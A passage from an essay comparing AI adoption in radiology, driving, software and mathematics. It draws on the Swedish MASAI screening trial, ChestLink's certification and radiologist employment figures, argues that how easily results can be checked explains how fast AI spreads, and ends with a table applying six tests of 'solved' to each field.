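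Better evidence has since come from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it marked suspicious areas. This cut readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 also showed 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance.

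Hinton was therefore right that AI would become very useful for reading scans, and it may read some scans better than a radiologist. But a person still read every scan in the Swedish trial, so the trial is much better evidence of how well radiologists work with AI than of what would happen without them.

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. It passes the rest to a person. In driving terms, it is a Level 4 system with a very small operating domain.

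Demand for radiologists has grown. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), found that American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places that year, and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

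The main reason for the difference is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study that found they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, overseeing scans and talking to patients. Even if AI did all the reading, a hospital with the same number of patients would still need 64% of its current radiologists. If cheaper, faster reading led doctors to order 56% more scans, and the other work grew in proportion, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before.

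Taxi drivers are more exposed to automation because driving takes up most of their working day. Waymo has to pay people to clean cars and close doors, but this work takes far fewer hours than driving. An AI that performs one task perfectly can therefore replace most of one job but only a third of another.

### Where the comparison worked

Someone who reasoned from driving in 2016 would have made better predictions about radiology than Hinton did. An early system did well on one kind of scan, proved less reliable in new places, and helped people more often than it replaced them. They would have been partly right about software, where AI still needs reviewers long after it began to write most of the code at some companies. But they would probably have greatly underestimated how fast it would improve, and they would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

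Differences in how well results can be checked explain most of this pattern. Lean can check a proof completely before anyone relies on it. Automatic tests catch many mistakes in software, but a maintainer needed more than 40 hours to write down what a good answer to one task would look like. In breast screening, the Swedish researchers had to follow women for two years to learn which cancers the radiologists had missed. A passenger in a robotaxi can't check a turn before the car makes it.

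In radiology, unsupervised AI scan reading has spread more slowly than robotaxis, even though a hospital can install the software without buying a fleet and the computer doesn't have to fit in a car. This also helps rule out the explanation that AI spreads slowly only when a company has to build and place physical machines. The effects of permission and legal liability are harder to separate from the difficulty of checking, since regulators are cautious partly because they can't easily verify how often the software fails.

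Three fields are also a small sample, and we knew how they had turned out before choosing them. The explanation would have more support if it correctly predicted a case whose outcome we don't yet know. It implies that AI should soon do very well at designing computer chips that engineers can test thoroughly in simulation, and should take longer to become able to work alone as a psychotherapist.

The table shows how the six tests of "solved" apply to all four fields. In the second test, the "limited area" is a set of chosen streets for self-driving cars, well-specified programming tasks for software, clearly stated problems for mathematics, and one type of scan for radiology.

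| Test | Driving (Waymo) | Software | Mathematics | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works alone in a limited area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for some normal chest X-rays |
| Fails less often than people | Yes, for injury crashes on ordinary streets | Unknown | Yes, when Lean checks the proof | On some scans |
| Needs no human help | No | No | Nearly, once someone has checked the statement | No |
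| Costs less than a person | Probably, on direct costs alone | Often, depending on review time | Probably, for problems it can solve | Unclear |
| Does everything people in the field do | No | No | No | No |
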